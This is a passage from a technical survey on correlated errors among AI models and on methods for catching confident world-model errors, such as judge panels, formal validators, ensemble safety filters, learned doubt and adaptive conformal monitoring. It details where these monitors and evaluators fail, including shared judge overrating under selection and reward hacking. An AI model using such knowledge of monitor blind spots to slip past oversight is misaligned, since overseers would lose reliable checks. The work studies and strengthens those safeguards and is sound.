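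$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. Engineers may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

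Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

They also found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The models judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check then proves 6 shared errors and misses 4. It would probably miss the error about the clean-up script, because models that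 assume the number means days will consistently accept "last week's backups survive" and reject "last week's backups are deleted".

Adding many models doesn't remove the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of June 2026. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Choosing one of the models' answers, by vote or any other rule, can't give a correct answer to those problems. The joint failure rate was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for science questions without answer options. The MATH-500 figure rests on only 17 problems, and a few faulty answer keys could account for part of it. Chen counted joint failures rather than identical answers, so the models would still disagree on some of these problems.

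There is less evidence from planning itself. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tests how agents recover from failures. Separate blocks of test runs with Qwen3-8B agreed 84.0% of the time on which actions were best, but the chosen action succeeded only 37.9% of the time. Some of the agreement came from ties in which every available action failed.

### Judges and the need for an anchor

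A panel of judges has fewer independent opinions than members. If $J$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

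Judges also can't measure their shared error by comparing scores. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved this for judges with the same split into shared and private error that applies to world models. Let $q$ be the real quality of a plan and $e_j$ the error of judge $j$. For any number $h$, the judge's score is

$$r_j = q + e_j = (q+h) + (e_j-h)$$

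Both versions give identical scores and disagreement, but the real quality differs by $h$. If five judges rate a plan's safety at 9 out of 10, the plan may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 3 and all five judges overrated it by six points. Telling these cases apart requires either an *anchor*, which is information about quality from outside the panel, or an extra assumption about the errors.

Choosing the best-scoring plan makes the problem worse, as it does for world models. If the judges' average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the expected overstatement for the best-scoring of $K$ plans is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, plus any constant offset. Going from 4 plans to 32 raises the square-root term by 58%.

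Engineers often use a stronger language model as the anchor, but that model can also be wrong, and its random errors look exactly like errors that all the judges share. Two anchors with independent errors would solve this. When Afrin and Shihab compared two anchor models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the anchors must therefore have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

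Averaging five judges' scores still helped on a set of 120 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each. The average overrated the chosen answer less than single judges did and picked correct answers slightly more often. None of the more elaborate rules, including one that penalised uncertainty, clearly chose better answers than the plain average. However, the model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems, so differences between the rules would have been hard to detect.

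Disagreement between judges can also be useful in training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on scores from two judges. Averaging the scores gave a worse result on a medical benchmark than using the better judge alone (0.307 against about 0.339), but ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges differed most raised the result to 0.347. Ignoring those answers removes errors that the judges don't share.

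Errors that models share can grow during training. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, studied models that reward themselves for matching their own majority answer, which reinforces confident mistakes. Rewards from a varied group of models improved results by 6.2% over the best self-rewarding method, but results were still 3.6% below those from training with verified answers.

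### Comparing plans and judging safety

*Wrong Together*, from November 2026, measures how much error language models share when they simulate survey respondents, not when they plan. Six models answered 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries, and the study compared their answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in error. About two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's estimate from another's removed it. Disagreement among the models identified bad estimates with an AUC of 0.87 for differences between countries, compared with 0.71 for single countries.

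If the models misjudge the risks of two plans by the same amount, comparing the plans cancels the error, as it did for the clearances of two paths. Suppose two clean-up scripts have a 31% and a 36% chance of deleting a file someone needs, and every model underestimates both by 30 percentage points. The models predict 1% and 6%, so they correctly rank the first script as safer. But an engineer who accepts any script with a predicted risk below 10% would accept both, even though their true risks are above that limit. The shared error doesn't cancel here because the engineer is comparing each prediction with a fixed number.

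Even the ranking can fail if the error affects only one plan, as with the oily aisle and the dry detour.

Outside data can correct a constant error. *Wrong Together* estimated the models' shared error for each question from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the disagreement between models did not change. Using disagreement to choose cases for human checking helped less. After the study set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining conclusive cases were wrong, down from 63.7%.

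### Testing predictions against a known world

To count hallucinations, researchers need to know the truth. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds on the unified definition from 2025 and specifies a *reference world*, which contains the true states and the rules that change them. It also specifies what the model can observe and which source takes priority when sources conflict. A hallucination is a claim that is false in the reference world, so a program with access to the whole world can label each answer automatically.

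The benchmark uses small grid worlds, chess positions and records of real command-line work. The table shows error rates for two leading models from earlier in 2026, both with reasoning turned on.

| What the question tests | GPT-5.5, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | GPT-5.5, command line | Claude Opus 4.6, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is in view | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
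| Remembering earlier observations | 5.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 25.2% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Recognising that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |

In the grid worlds, the cause-and-effect questions often require the model to predict what fire, floods or pressure plates will do next, which is close to what a planner needs to do. On the command line, those questions are mostly about the causes of events already recorded, and the models did much better. Their bigger problem there was giving a definite answer when the right one was "cannot determine". The clean-up script is a similar case if nothing the agent has read states the tool's unit.

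More reasoning didn't reliably improve prediction. In the grid worlds, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's cause-and-effect errors from 20.1% to 25.2%. Feedback sometimes helped. The error rates of reasoning models fell by up to 13.2% when they answered questions while moving through a grid, though errors on memory questions and long tasks could rise.

*HalluWorld* measures each model's errors but not how often several models make the same false prediction. Some of its results suggest that a mixed group of models would disagree. On a level where models must predict which tiles a flood will leave passable, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time.

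### Checking a written plan from outside

Running a program on test cases checks it against real results instead of other models' outputs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, running the coding agents' programs exposed five that crashed and four that gave wrong answers. But 21 of the 48 programs that passed all 200 tests failed at least once in the later million cases. Many of the programs with the shared circle mistake failed on 419 of those million cases. A program with that failure rate has only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

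A formal validator checks a plan against written rules. The standard one, VAL, takes a description of the available actions written in PDDL, a formal language. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains that VAL checks whether each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it, and reports the first action that fails. VAL also checks that the plan achieves its goal. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdict as a reward in training. The verdict is reliable if the rules are right, but a language model often writes the rules too. If the model wrongly writes that the clean-up tool counts in days, VAL will approve the script.

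*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tests machine-written rules on plans already known to work. If VAL rejects one of these plans, the rules contain a mistake. This finds rules that are too strict or that omit an effect the goal depends on. It can easily miss an omitted side effect, such as the loss of the backups, because the plans still reach their goals even when the rules leave it out.

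*PDDLCoder* (2026) has a separate language model check the plan against the original written description, without seeing the generated rules. This reviewer can catch a plan that moves a ring from underneath another ring, even if those rules allow it. But because the reviewer is also a language model, it may still make the same wrong assumption about the clean-up tool.

Executing the plan exposes some errors that reviewers miss. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) studied a text game in which some planners acted on assumptions about rooms they hadn't seen. In 809 of 3,953 rounds, a move led to a different room than planned. In 805 of those rounds, the game rejected a later action, which revealed the mistake. A rejected action in a game does no harm, but the file server would carry out the delete command.

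Engineers can avoid that damage by running the script on a copy of the server first. The copy has to include the real clean-up tool, because a simulated one might repeat the wrong assumption. It also has to include recent files. If an engineer who also thinks the number means days fills the copy only with files from last year, the script will delete the files everyone expected it to, and the test won't reveal the mistake.

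## What can catch a confident error before the machine acts?

A check can catch a confident error before the machine acts if the model's inputs reveal that the planned movement is unfamiliar. Researchers have built such checks from ensembles, signals inside a single world model, and extra networks trained to recognise impossible or poorly supported predictions. Most of these checks are trained on the same recordings as the world model, which limits what they can find.

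### Treating disagreement as a failure

A safety filter replaces a proposed action when it predicts an unsafe outcome. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe. Their results are the best evidence that ensemble disagreement can prevent accidents.

They started from a filter that ignores uncertainty. A classifier, trained on labelled recordings, gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure, such as a dropped block. The filter also needs to know whether the robot can still avoid a failure later on, so it learns a safety value $V$ from rollouts in the world model. Apart from a discount factor that helps with training, the rule is

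$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that the model predicts after action $a$. The maximum assumes that the robot takes the best available action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along that course. If $V$ is negative, the model predicts that every course ends in failure. When a planner or a person proposes an action, the filter checks the value of the state it leads to. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. If not, the robot takes the fallback action, which is the one with the highest value.

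A filter like this inherits the model's hallucinations. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that it did not enter in any recording. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot, so the filter rates the approach as safe.

UNISafe adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks. Each receives the current latent state and the action, and predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. UNISafe measures how much these distributions differ by taking the entropy of their mixture and subtracting their average entropy. For two networks whose predictions are $\Delta$ apart and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, this *divergence* works out as

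$$u = \log 2 - \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the two predictions are 2 centimetres apart and both networks predict a scatter of 1 centimetre, $u$ is 0.38. If they predict a scatter of 10 centimetres instead, $u$ falls to 0.005. A gap therefore raises $u$ much only when it is large compared with the predicted scatter.

The filter then replaces the margin with

$$\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

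where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. Any predicted step with a divergence above $\epsilon$ now counts as a failure, just like a dropped block. This has a useful side effect. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement could start high in a rollout and then fall while the error kept growing. Because $V$ keeps the worst moment, an early spike in divergence still counts after the networks have come to agree again.

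Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ using conformal prediction on recordings held out of training, 100 of them for the block task described below. For each recording, they found the level that 95% of its steps stayed below, and they set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. This limits false alarms on familiar recordings, but it doesn't limit missed hazards, because the calibration recordings contain no unfamiliar situations.

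#### A car, a stack of blocks and a Jenga tower

The researchers tested the filter on three tasks. A simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle, after training on 1,000 recordings that stayed well clear of it and 50 random ones. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. A real arm had to take a block out of a Jenga tower. For the Jenga test, they replayed 50 action sequences that had each knocked the tower over. The table shows how many runs ended in failure.

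| Task | No filter | Filter without the ensemble | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 181 starts facing the obstacle | not reported | 37% | 18% |
| Block stack | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Block stack with varied size, weight and friction | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Jenga replays | 100% (by selection) | 82% | 8% |

The added safety somewhat reduced progress. On the standard block task, UNISafe replaced 38% of the proposed actions and timed out in 8% of runs, compared with 7% and 1% for the filter without the ensemble. A version that used the plain variance of the networks' predictions had slightly fewer failures (18%), but 28% of its runs timed out.

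The ensemble helped most when the recordings contained few failures. With no random recordings of the car, the plain filter told safe states from unsafe ones no better than guessing (balanced accuracy 0.50), while UNISafe reached 0.84. With 500 or more random recordings, both reached 0.97.

Seo and colleagues also trained a policy for the block task with a penalty on the same divergence instead of the filter, much as MOPO penalizes its own measure of uncertainty. That policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe to it cut failures to 26%, although a third of the runs then timed out. A large predicted reward can outweigh a penalty but not the filter's limit.

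These results look very different from those in Wang's arena, where avoiding disagreement did not reduce collisions. One likely reason is that UNISafe has a separate classifier for known failures, so it doesn't have to rely on disagreement alone to detect danger. Another is that the dangerous movements in these tasks were unusual. Few recordings showed the arm dragging a tower sideways, so the networks had little data to constrain their predictions.

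The test in the third row of the table varied friction and the visible size of the blocks at the same time, so it doesn't show whether UNISafe can detect a hidden change in friction alone. The car experiment also relied on the car's true position, which the researchers used to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the arena. They acknowledge that the model may still mispredict a familiar-looking transition, and they assume that no unknown disturbance occurs.

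UNISafe can stop the robot when even the fallback action has a divergence above the threshold. It did so in the Jenga task when the images looked very different from the training data, but not when only the colour of the target block had changed. At the oil patch the divergence would be low, so UNISafe would let the robot continue.

### Signals of poor data coverage

Ensembles are one way to detect unfamiliar situations, but a single generative world model also produces signals that rise where its training data is sparse. Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage and that engineers can therefore predict where it will occur. To test this, they built MMBench2, which contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects, mazes and arcade games. It also includes the true actions and rewards, and working simulators for collecting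 more data. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten for later.

Their model generates each new frame by refining random noise in several steps. The table lists the three kinds of hallucination they describe and the signal they designed for each.

| Kind of hallucination | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual: the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene | An unseen maze appears with the walls of a maze from training | Re-encoding error: how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes that image again |
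| Action-marginalised: the prediction barely depends on the action | The video continues in much the same way whatever the agent does | Flow instability: how much the predicted frame still changes in the later refinement steps |
| Scene-diverging: a rollout reaches an impossible event | In Pong, a ball that has left play jumps back in | Seed variance: the spread of predictions that start from different random noise |

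With $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder, the first signal is

$$u_r = \left\| \hat z - E(D(\hat z)) \right\|$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted latent state. All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical amount of motion. None of them needs labels or further training.

Each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality across 9,000 unseen clips from the training tasks. With results grouped by task, the signals had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 for detecting cases where the model ignored actions, and 0.92 to 0.94 for detecting rollouts that were no better than repeating the last frame.

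The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the amount of motion alone had an AUC of 0.93. These figures are also grouped by task, so they mostly show which tasks the model handles badly. To reject one bad plan among hundreds for the same task, an engineer needs to know how well the signals rank those plans.

The evidence that poor training coverage causes hallucination is mixed. The number of training frames for a task barely predicted hallucination (AUCs of 0.60 and 0.53), though many frames can show the same few situations. Distance to the nearest training examples, a more direct measure of coverage, did better (0.81 and 0.73) but not as well as the three signals. However, in maps of four tasks, the re-encoding error rises towards the edges of the region that the recordings cover.

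The best support comes from adding or reweighting data. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 smallest supplied only 0.7%. After further training that weighted every task equally, rollouts improved, all three signals fell, and predictions depended more on the agent's actions.

#### Collecting the missing data

The signals can also guide data collection. A planner searches for the course with the highest predicted re-encoding error over the next 32 steps, and the agent follows it for 16 steps before planning again. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories this way for each of the ten tasks they had held back, then fine-tuned the world model and used it to plan.

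On a scale from 0 to 1, planning scored 0.28 before fine-tuning and 0.33 after it. Recordings by expert policies or by people gave 0.36, and all sources together gave 0.39. Recordings of random actions lowered the score to 0.23, so more data helped only when it covered situations that mattered for the task. Each task was tested only three times, so small differences are unreliable. On ten tasks from the original training set, recordings in which the agent did nothing gave a slightly higher score (0.32) than all the sources combined (0.31).

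This method is designed to send the agent where the model is likely to be wrong. That is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would need independent protection while it explored.

The coverage argument applies to the oil patch in one sense, since the recordings contain no oil, but the three signals would not show the engineers that they need to record some. The model predicts an ordinary dry aisle, which should change little when decoded and encoded again. The refinement steps should settle quickly, and different noise should produce much the same frame. The planner that searches for high re-encoding error would therefore also pass over the aisle. Hansen and Wang did not test a change in dynamics that leaves the images the same, so their claim that hallucination is predictable covers only gaps that show up in the model's inputs.

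### Detecting impossible predictions

A different approach is to check whether the predicted state could follow from the current one at all. Zhao and colleagues tried this for agents that plan through intermediate goals. Their evaluator estimates the number of steps $D$ from a state $s$ to a proposed goal $g$, using the rule

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

where $s'$ is the state that came next. The value is zero once the agent reaches the goal, and infinite if the episode ends without reaching it. For an impossible goal the count never gets back to zero, so each update pushes the estimate higher until it reaches the evaluator's ceiling of 16 steps.

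The evaluator also needs impossible goals in its training data. Zhao and colleagues took half of the goals from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's proposals. The other episodes supply real states that can't be reached, and the generator supplies states that can't exist, such as a grid with no agent in it.

In one test on the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the states the generator proposed could never exist, and about 5% could exist but were no longer reachable by the agent. Adding the evaluator made the agent choose these states as goals less often and succeed more often on new layouts. The same design helped a second planner and a Dyna agent, which used it to discard impossible simulated states before learning from them.

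#### MEND

Alrasheed and colleagues apply the idea to individual predictions. Their detector, MEND, never sees the world model's output in training. It learns from about 500 recorded trajectories. The researchers take the true next latent state, add random noise, and train a network to estimate the direction back to the clean state, given the current one. When the network receives a world model's prediction instead, it produces a correction $s_\theta$, and the score is its squared length,

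$$\left\| s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \right\|^2$$

A prediction needs only a small correction if it is close to a state that could actually come next, but a large one if it shows the agent inside a wall. Because the latent state is a grid of image patches, the correction also shows which part of the predicted scene is wrong.

The tests used DINO-WM on two navigation tasks. MEND separated the less accurate half of the predictions from the more accurate half with an AUC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, while a simple bell-curve model of valid states scored 0.65 and 0.63. MEND also located the wrong patches fairly well, even late in a rollout. Moving a prediction along the correction made it more accurate in at least 98% of cases, but reduced the error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. Because the tests labelled half of all predictions as wrong, the AUC measures how well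 MEND separates predictions by ordinary accuracy. The tests don't show how often MEND would stop an unsafe plan.

MEND detects only states that could not follow the current one under any action, so it misses predictions that would be correct for a different action. The researchers also tried a network that infers the action from two consecutive states and compares it with the real one, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. The round-trip check by Tian and colleagues uses a similar comparison and nearly doubled success on the same task. The results may differ because a search pushes plans towards mismatches between actions and predicted states, whereas ordinary wrong predictions usually remain consistent with their actions.

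MEND cannot catch errors that lead to another plausible future, as Alrasheed and colleagues point out. The workshop robot makes this kind of error. In the recordings, a robot at the start of the bend is very often safely round it a moment later, so the prediction needs almost no correction.

### Doubt that follows the evidence

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, build the check into the world model. Their method, LucidWM, works with models such as DreamerV3 whose latent states consist of categories. These models assign a probability to each category of the next state, but the probabilities alone don't show whether a confident prediction rests on many similar recordings or on none.

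LucidWM reads the network's output as an amount of evidence for each category. The relative amounts give the prediction, and the total $S$ gives a level of *doubt*,

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

where $W$ is a constant, usually 2. With 8 units of evidence the doubt is 0.20, and with 198 units it is 0.01. By this formula, a standard DreamerV3 model treats every transition as though it had 198 units of evidence behind it, including transitions it has never seen.

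Ordinary training doesn't determine the total evidence, because many different totals give the same prediction. Wen and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the evidence towards zero, so evidence should remain only where recordings keep raising it.

The agent converts each step's doubt $u$ into a *trust* value close to $1-u$, then multiplies these values along the rollout. If every step has a doubt of 0.05, the product falls to about 0.54 after 15 steps. A planner can weight each predicted reward by the product up to that step, so rewards at the end of a poorly supported rollout count for little.

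In a planner that uses penalties, this weighting can make a doubtful route look better than it should. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points but trust has dropped to 0.2, the predicted fall adds a penalty of only 20. Engineers could avoid this by penalizing low trust, as UNISafe penalizes divergence.

#### Comparison with ensembles

Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with 17 other signals on four world models. In one test, they opened a sealed room in a maze after training and measured how well each signal distinguished the new room from familiar ones. For DreamerV3, LucidWM had an AUC of 0.77, while an ensemble of full models, which took three times the compute, had 0.21. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the ensemble usually disagreed less in the new room than in the familiar ones. The new room had familiar walls, which may have led the models to make similar predictions. On the other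 three world models, LucidWM scored between 0.82 and 0.96, and an ensemble of prediction networks, which took less compute than one of full models, scored between 0.33 and 0.83.

A second test replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones. For DreamerV3, average doubt rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, depending on the task, while the disagreement of the lower-compute ensemble changed little (by a factor of 0.9 to 1.04). These ratios are weaker evidence than the AUCs, because adding a positive constant to a signal brings its ratio closer to 1 without changing how well the signal separates good rollouts from bad ones.

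Doubt also rose above its alarm level before each of 20 consecutive falls by a simulated walker. The entropy of the predictions, a common measure of uncertainty, did not warn of any of them. In a test with a running figure, the researchers multiplied trust along the rollout and discarded the least trusted fifth of imagined steps. This removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when they used the doubt of each step alone.

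In the navigation demonstration, the researchers repainted a dead end in the maze. An agent that turned round whenever its uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without that rule took 362. Each version was run only once. The paint had not made the dead end any more dangerous or changed how the agent moved, so the rule was responding to an unfamiliar appearance, which happened to be in a place the agent should leave.

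LucidWM is designed to base a model's doubt on how many examples it has seen. In the simplest case, where the model keeps a separate record for each pair of a scene and an action, Wen and colleagues prove that the doubt is $W/(W+N)$ after $N$ examples of the pair. If the workshop recordings contain 1,000 left turns at this bend, the formula gives 0.002 for a left turn on the oil, because the count doesn't distinguish an oily floor from a dry one. That is below the method's minimum of 0.01, so the robot's doubt about the turn would be set to the minimum.

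### Distance from the training data

Engineers can also measure unfamiliarity directly. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the current latent state to the closest examples in the training data. A density score uses a separate model to estimate how common such a state is in that data. Neither score depends on disagreement between networks, so both can flag an unfamiliar state even when an ensemble's members all extrapolate the same way. If the workshop recordings stop at 1 metre per second, five models may agree on too short a stopping distance at 2 metres per second, but that speed is still outside the recorded range.

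Results have been uneven, partly because they depend on which point the score measures. Seo and colleagues tested density scores on a version of the car task in which no recording showed the car entering the forbidden area. The table compares these scores with UNISafe's divergence.

| Signal | Balanced accuracy of the safety value | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state alone | 0.78 | 64% |
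| Density of the latent state and action together | 0.93 | 77% |
| Divergence of the ensemble | 0.94 | 97% |

The density of the state alone did worst because it is measured on the predicted state, and the world model turns unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions. Including the action helps because the score can then reflect an unusual action in a familiar state. Tian and colleagues saw the same weakness in optimised plans, whose final predicted states resembled real ones.

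The last two rows have nearly the same accuracy but very different safety. A plausible explanation is that the policy selects actions with a high safety value, so it tends to find the states whose value is wrongly high, even if there are few of them.

Distances in a latent space also have no fixed meaning. Two states can be close because the encoder leaves out the feature that distinguishes them, or far apart because of a harmless change in lighting. When Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in rollouts with random ones, the nearest-neighbour distance fell in 8 of 16 model-task combinations. In the lunar lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, the measure of state unfamiliarity barely changed when every movement was scaled.

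### Predicting the error directly

All of these scores measure something that tends to accompany error. A second model can instead learn to predict the size of the error. Lahlou and colleagues set out this approach in *DEUP*, whose name stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. The engineers run the main model on examples that it did not train on, record its loss on each, and train an error predictor on those losses. They then subtract an estimate of the part that comes from randomness:

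$$\hat u(x) = \hat e(x) - \hat a(x)$$

Here $\hat e(x)$ is the predicted loss and $\hat a(x)$ is the estimated aleatoric part.

Checking predictions against new recordings can reveal errors that ensemble disagreement does not show. Suppose all five workshop models smooth over the join between concrete and rubber flooring, and so misplace the robot there by 30 centimetres. The models disagree little because they share the mistake. If the real scatter in the robot's position has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the average squared error on new recordings of the join is $0.30^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0925$ square metres. Subtracting the variance of the real scatter, 0.0025, leaves 0.09, the square of the shared error.

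The subtraction works only if $\hat a$ measures only the random scatter. A network that learns its own variance can absorb its systematic error into that variance, so that its estimate of the scatter is also 0.0925 and the difference is zero. The engineers can get a better estimate by repeating the same movement several times at the same spot and measuring how much the outcomes vary. For safety they may not need to subtract anything, because a robot should keep clear of a pillar whether the error in its predicted position is random or systematic.

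An error predictor needs examples of errors, and it has the same trouble with unfamiliar situations as any other network. If none of its examples involve oil, it will predict the small error typical of a dry floor. Examples from ordinary driving may also be a poor guide to the plans a planner selects. The engineers could address this by running the planner's chosen plans under supervision and adding the resulting errors to the training set. The collision predictor in Wang's arena also learned from recorded outcomes, but predicted crashes instead of errors.

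### Which errors remain

The final table compares the methods on three problems in the workshop. The data gap is a plan to drive at 2 metres per second when the recordings only go up to 1, so the gap is visible in the planned action. The hidden change is the oil, and the built-in error is the free space that the laser scanner recorded behind a glass partition because its beam passed through the glass. The published tests mostly cover the first problem, and most entries for the other two are inferred from how the methods work.

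Nearly every method misses the oil for the same reason an ensemble does. If oil and a dry floor give the same observations, any score computed before the robot moves is also the same. Some missed hazards are avoidable, because most of these detectors use the world model's own latent states. Khan and Šiljak's small classifier recognised changed friction much better from raw video than from the encoder's output. A detector with its own encoder and a few frames of motion might therefore pick up evidence that is missing from the world model's latent states, but only if someone has trained it to recognise such evidence.

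The glass is harder to find with any of these methods because the recordings match the wrong prediction. An error predictor can help if the engineers measure outcomes with an instrument that detects glass.

| Method | Data gap that shows in the inputs | Hidden change in dynamics | Error built into the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble divergence (UNISafe) | Often catches it, unless the members extrapolate alike | Misses it | Usually misses it, though a disagreement penalty partly made up for faulty labels on Wall |
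| Re-encoding error, flow instability and seed variance (Hansen and Wang) | Often catch it, at least when comparing whole tasks | Miss it | Miss it |
| Goal evaluator (Zhao and colleagues) | Catches goals that the agent can't reach | Misses it if the robot normally reaches the goal | Misses it |
| MEND | Catches it if the predicted state could not follow the current one | Misses it if the prediction would be right under the old dynamics | Misses it |
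| Learned doubt (LucidWM) | Often catches it, but also reacts to harmless novelty | Misses it | Misses it |
| Distance from the training data | Can catch it when the score includes the action; unreliable on predicted states | Misses it | Misses it |
| Error prediction (DEUP) | Catches it if the error examples include similar cases | Catches it only if the inputs show the change and the examples include it | Catches it only if a more accurate instrument measured the outcomes |

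## What can catch a confident error once the machine is moving?

Once the machine is moving, it can compare each prediction with what its sensors record a moment later. The difference, called the residual, includes the error that all the models share, so it can expose a mistake they all agree on.

### Why the residual exposes shared error

Let $y$ now be the robot's true position after its next step. The ensemble's average prediction is $y + c + \bar u$, where $c$ is the shared error and $\bar u$ the average private error. If the sensor reads $y + m$, where $m$ is the sensor's own error, the residual is

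$$(y + m) - (y + c + \bar u) = m - c - \bar u$$

Unlike disagreement, the residual includes $c$, which is why it rose on the slippery floor in Push-T while disagreement fell. If all five models predict that the workshop robot will follow the bend, but it slides 10 centimetres wide in one step, the residual is about 10 centimetres however closely the models agree. A single model is enough to compute it.

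The formula also shows that an error can go undetected if the models learned from the same faulty sensor, as with the laser scanner and the glass partition. In that case $c$ contains $m$, and the two cancel.

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the residual passes a fixed threshold. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares several future states predicted at each moment with the real ones and averages the difference over all measured variables. For a fully trained model, this average stayed largely flat in normal operation, so a fixed threshold was sufficient. Choosing a threshold is harder when a model's normal error varies from task to task.

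### A range that adjusts itself

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a range that new errors fall within at a chosen rate, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. A robot that drives onto oil breaks that condition. Gibbs and Candès removed this condition in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) by adjusting the range while the system runs.

Suppose engineers accept misses on a share $\alpha$ of steps, where a miss is an error larger than the current radius of the range. The method keeps a working rate $\alpha_t$ and sets the radius so that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors would fall inside it. After each step it updates the rate:

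$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0475, which widens the range. A step without a miss raises the rate by 0.0025, which narrows the range slightly.

If the working rate falls below zero, the radius becomes infinite and the next step can't be a miss. This limits how many misses can accumulate, and Gibbs and Candès prove that over $T$ steps

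$$\left|\text{miss rate} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

whatever process produces the data. If the working rate starts at 5%, the right-hand side after 1,000 steps is $(0.95+0.05)/(1000 \times 0.05) = 0.02$. The miss rate is therefore at most 7%, or 70 steps.

The bound doesn't specify when the 70 misses occur, and they can come close together. Suppose the errors have been shrinking, and 180 steps in a row have passed without a miss. The working rate will have risen from 0.05 to 0.50, so the range covers only half of the past errors. If the robot now reaches the oil, the range could miss eleven times in a row before the radius becomes infinite. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adds bounds for shorter periods, but they depend on how smoothly the errors behave and don't apply to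 each individual step either.

An infinite radius makes every action look unsafe, so many systems cap the radius, which weakens the bound. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) applies a similar update to the assumed acceleration limit of moving obstacles. Each time that limit hits its cap, the bound on the miss rate over $T$ updates loosens by up to $1/T$. Over 1,000 updates, hitting the cap 40 times would add up to four percentage points.

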